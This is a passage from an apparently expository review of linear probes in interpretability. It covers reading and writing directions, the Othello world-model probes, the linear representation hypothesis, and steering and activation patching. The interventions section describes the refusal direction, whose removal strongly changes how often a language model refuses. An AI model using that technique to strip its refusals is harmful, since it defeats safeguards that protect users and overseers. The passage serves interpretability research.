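Suppose the probe reads the right property and the network uses it. It is then tempting to treat the probe's direction as the place where the property is stored, and to add that direction to the activations in order to turn the property up. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, explain why this can fail. They describe a representation as a sum

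x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m,

where z_i is the strength of feature i and a_i is the direction along which the network writes it. A linear probe b_i reads the feature by computing b_i·x. For the reading to equal z_i, two things must hold:

- b_i·a_i = 1, so that the probe responds to its own feature;
- b_i·a_j = 0 for every other feature j, so that it ignores the rest.

Neither condition requires b_i to point along a_i. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with features for cats and happiness. For a numerical example, suppose the network writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.8, 0.6). The probe for "cat" must be perpendicular to the writing direction of "happy", which gives (1, −1.33), and the probe for "happy" is (0, 1.67). Both probes read their features perfectly, although the "cat" probe is 53 degrees from the writing direction of "cat".

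Adding the "cat" probe's vector to the activations raises the "cat" reading by 2.8 but lowers the "happy" reading by 2.2. Adding the writing direction (1, 0) instead raises the "cat" reading by 1 and leaves the "happy" reading unchanged.

The angle can be much wider. In a simplified version of Garg and colleagues' construction, take nearly perpendicular unit vectors c_i, one for each feature, and append two coordinates:

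a_i = (c_i, 10, 0) and b_i = (c_i, 0, 10).

The product b_i·a_j equals c_i·c_j because the tens in b_i and a_j lie in perpendicular directions. Each probe therefore still reads its own feature at full strength and barely responds to the others. But the cosine between a_i and b_i is 1/101, so the reading and writing directions for the same feature are almost perpendicular. The writing directions are all nearly parallel, with a cosine of 0.99 between them, and so are the probes.

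What makes this possible is the length of the vectors. Since b_i·a_i = 1, the cosine of the angle between them is

1 / (‖a_i‖ ‖b_i‖),

which is small only if the product of the lengths is large. Garg and colleagues prove the general version. If no vector is longer than γ and every reading is accurate to within ε, the cosine is at least (1 − ε)/γ². With lengths of at most 1 and no error, reading and writing directions must be identical, and the directions for different features must be perpendicular. In the construction above, every vector has length √101, and the cosine sits exactly at the bound.

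There is some reason to expect the product of the lengths to be small in real networks. If the activations contain noise of variance σ² in every direction, the reading picks up noise of variance σ²‖b_i‖², so long probe vectors are unreliable. A penalty on the probe's weights also shortens them. But noise in real layers differs greatly between directions, and a probe vector can be long in directions where the activations hardly vary without picking up much noise. The study of instruction hierarchies found an average cosine of 0.02 between the discriminant direction and the difference of means, which corresponds to a product of 50.

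The difference of means δ corresponds closely to writing a feature, and the discriminant direction Σ⁻¹δ to reading it. If the other features are independent of the label, they average out when the class means are subtracted, so δ is a multiple of a_i. Σ⁻¹δ is better for reading the feature because it tilts away from the other features. This fits Marks and Tegmark's steering experiment, in which the difference of means worked far better than logistic regression. It also complicates Palit and colleagues' study, which reported accuracies for a discriminant direction but traced circuits for the difference of means.

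If the other features correlate with the label, δ also contains some of their writing directions. Anyone who claims that a direction writes a property should therefore add that direction to the activations and check the readings of other properties as well as the intended one.

### What a failed linear probe shows

A probe's failure is even weaker evidence of how a network works. The best-known example is the Othello network mentioned earlier. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes how this small GPT-style model learned to continue partial games with legal moves without being told that there was a board. According to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), the researchers then trained 64 nonlinear probes, one for each square, to classify the square as black, white or empty.

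*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that linear probes could recover the board when the labels recorded whether each stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Earlier linear probes had done poorly because their labels recorded each stone's colour. Nonlinear probes were accurate with those colour labels, so the network had seemed to store the board in a nonlinear form.

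A rough calculation suggests that the first linear probes missed the colours of the stones almost completely. Averaged over a full game, about 47% of the squares are empty. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every stone at random would be right about 73% of the time, near the top of the 62–75% range that Lee and colleagues give for the failed probes. The network did encode the colours, but not in a form that a linear probe could read.

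In the 2023 study, the relabelling raised accuracy and also made it possible to change the board inside the network by adding vectors to the activations. The network's choice of moves changed accordingly. The earlier study had already steered the network through its nonlinear probes, which is good evidence that the network represented the board even though linear probes had failed to find that representation.

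A linear probe can succeed on a representation that the network does not use to choose its output. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a one-layer Othello model plays legal moves about 95% of the time, and that linear probes read the board from its first layer about as well as from the first layer of larger models. But editing that representation showed that the one-layer model does not use it to choose its moves, whereas a four-layer model does.

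A network can also use information that a linear probe mostly fails to recover. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, using a nonlinear output layer instead of the usual linear one. The network answered about 95% of new problems correctly, while a linear probe on the same activations was right about 20% of the time. With some random seeds, the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the linear probe also worked.

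Even features that a network writes along straight lines may be out of a linear probe's reach. Suppose that at most k of m possible features are active on any input. Classical results on compressed sensing show that a nonlinear decoder can recover them all from a number of activations proportional to k log(m/k). Garg and colleagues prove that linear probes need at least on the order of

(k² / log k) log(m/k)

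activations, and that about k² log m are enough. Doubling the number of active features thus roughly doubles the activations a nonlinear decoder needs, and roughly quadruples what linear probes need. Between the two limits, every feature has its own writing direction and is fully recoverable, but some linear probes must fail, because too many other features interfere.

Claiming that a property is absent requires trying other definitions of the label and more powerful readouts, with enough data to rule out a poor fit as the cause of a low score. Even then, the score gives only a lower bound on the information. The safer claim is usually that a linear readout cannot recover the property under the definition tested.

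### The linear representation hypothesis

Many researchers infer more from a successful probe than all this would justify, because of the linear representation hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues popularised in 2022, is that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. A neuron in the next layer begins by taking a weighted sum of the activations, so it can pick out a feature in one step if the feature has a direction. If the hypothesis holds for a label, a linear probe extracts the label in much the same way as the network does.

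There is strong evidence that networks represent some features linearly. Lee and colleagues list sentiment, political outlook, latitude and longitude, and many other properties. They also list exceptions, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and a type of recurrent network that stores a token's position in nested shells. Relations that are common in the training data, such as the one between a country and its capital, tend to be linear, while rarer ones, such as the one between a company and its chief executive, often are not.

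The strong form of the hypothesis, that all features are linear, is therefore false, and the weak form, that some are, is too loose for any experiment to refute. Lee and colleagues propose that researchers name the model, layer, feature and data for every claim, and say whether it concerns formation or use. This would take little effort and would stop researchers from citing a linear sentiment feature in one model as grounds for probing for deception in another.

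A linear probe can also succeed when the representation has a richer structure than one direction per feature. A straight line can cut any one of seven points on a circle off from the other six, so a probe for "Tuesday" would work even though the network places the days on a circle. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, give a more general example. If a network stored the sequence 2, 1, 7 just by adding up directions for the three numbers, it could not tell it from 2, 7, 1. They propose that networks instead bind each item f to its position r and add up the products:

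h = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …,

where ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. Reading the item in a given position from such a sum is a linear operation, so linear probes succeed.

Zhang and McCoy fitted this formula, followed by a linear map, to small recurrent networks that copy or reverse sequences of six tokens. When they fed the approximations back into the networks, the output was right 99.97% of the time. Probes calculated from the formula did about as well as trained probes. For sentences in large language models the fit was looser, with R² above 0.60. A successful probe for "the second token is 1" is therefore consistent with both accounts.

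Saurez and colleagues go further than the hypothesis and argue that the transformer architecture makes linear readability inevitable. Attention uses linear maps to pass information between tokens, and the final layer uses another to turn activations into token scores. They argue that any feature passing through such a linear interface must occupy the same subspace in every context.

Their theorem is weaker than this suggests, because it assumes what we would want it to prove. It covers only "communicable" features, defined as those whose value in every context is given by some weighted sum of the activations. The linear maps inside the network do not force features to have this property. A linear map can carry x₁ and x₂ from one token to another, and so transmit the sign of x₁x₂, without any part of the network reading that sign linearly. The argument is convincing at the output, where the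 network must express its predictions as linear scores, and the modular division experiment supports it there. Yet Lee and colleagues observe that probes usually work best in the middle layers, and that most of the nonlinear representations in their survey were found in the last layer. Saurez and colleagues also accept that the theorem may not cover features that only control which tokens receive attention.

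One persuasive result comes from a probe that needs no labelled examples. It uses the activations for a class name, such as "France", as the direction for recognising descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this probe picked the right country out of five 83% of the time and the right kind of animal out of six 84% of the time, but the right emotion out of six only 52% of the time. These scores are inflated because each comes from the best of many attention heads. Still, nobody fitted the directions to the descriptions, so the pattern cannot be a product of a flexible probe.

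### Interventions along a direction

The best way to test whether a network uses a direction is to change the activations along it and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Barez and colleagues describe a widely studied example, the refusal direction. It is the difference between a language model's average activations on requests it refuses and on requests it accepts. Adding or removing this direction strongly changes how often the model refuses. Together with the Othello edits and Marks and Tegmark's truth direction, this result shows that some directions that predict a label also influence the corresponding behaviour.

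Adding a large vector to the activations is a crude test because it can push them to values they never reach on real inputs, move several features at once, or produce the expected behaviour through a pathway the network does not normally use. Barez and colleagues therefore treat successful steering as evidence of causal influence, not as an explanation of the mechanism. They add that a direction found with one model or dataset may not work with another.

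Activation patching stays closer to what the network normally does. The experimenter takes an input x₁ that has the property and an input x₂ that lacks it, and gives the second the first one's value along the probe's direction. If b reads the property, a writes it and b·a = 1, the edited activations are

x₂ + (b·x₁ − b·x₂) a.

The reading becomes b·x₁, the same as for the first input, and the readings of other features don't change as long as their probes are perpendicular to a. If the output shifts towards what x₁ would have produced, and an edit of the same size along a random direction does not cause this shift, then the network uses what the probe reads, at that layer and on inputs of that kind.

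Patching tests whether the direction is enough to change the behaviour, while erasure tests whether the behaviour persists without it. The results can differ when the network stores several copies of the information. A claim about mechanism also requires finding the components that write the property and the ones that read it, then showing that interrupting the path between them has the predicted effect.
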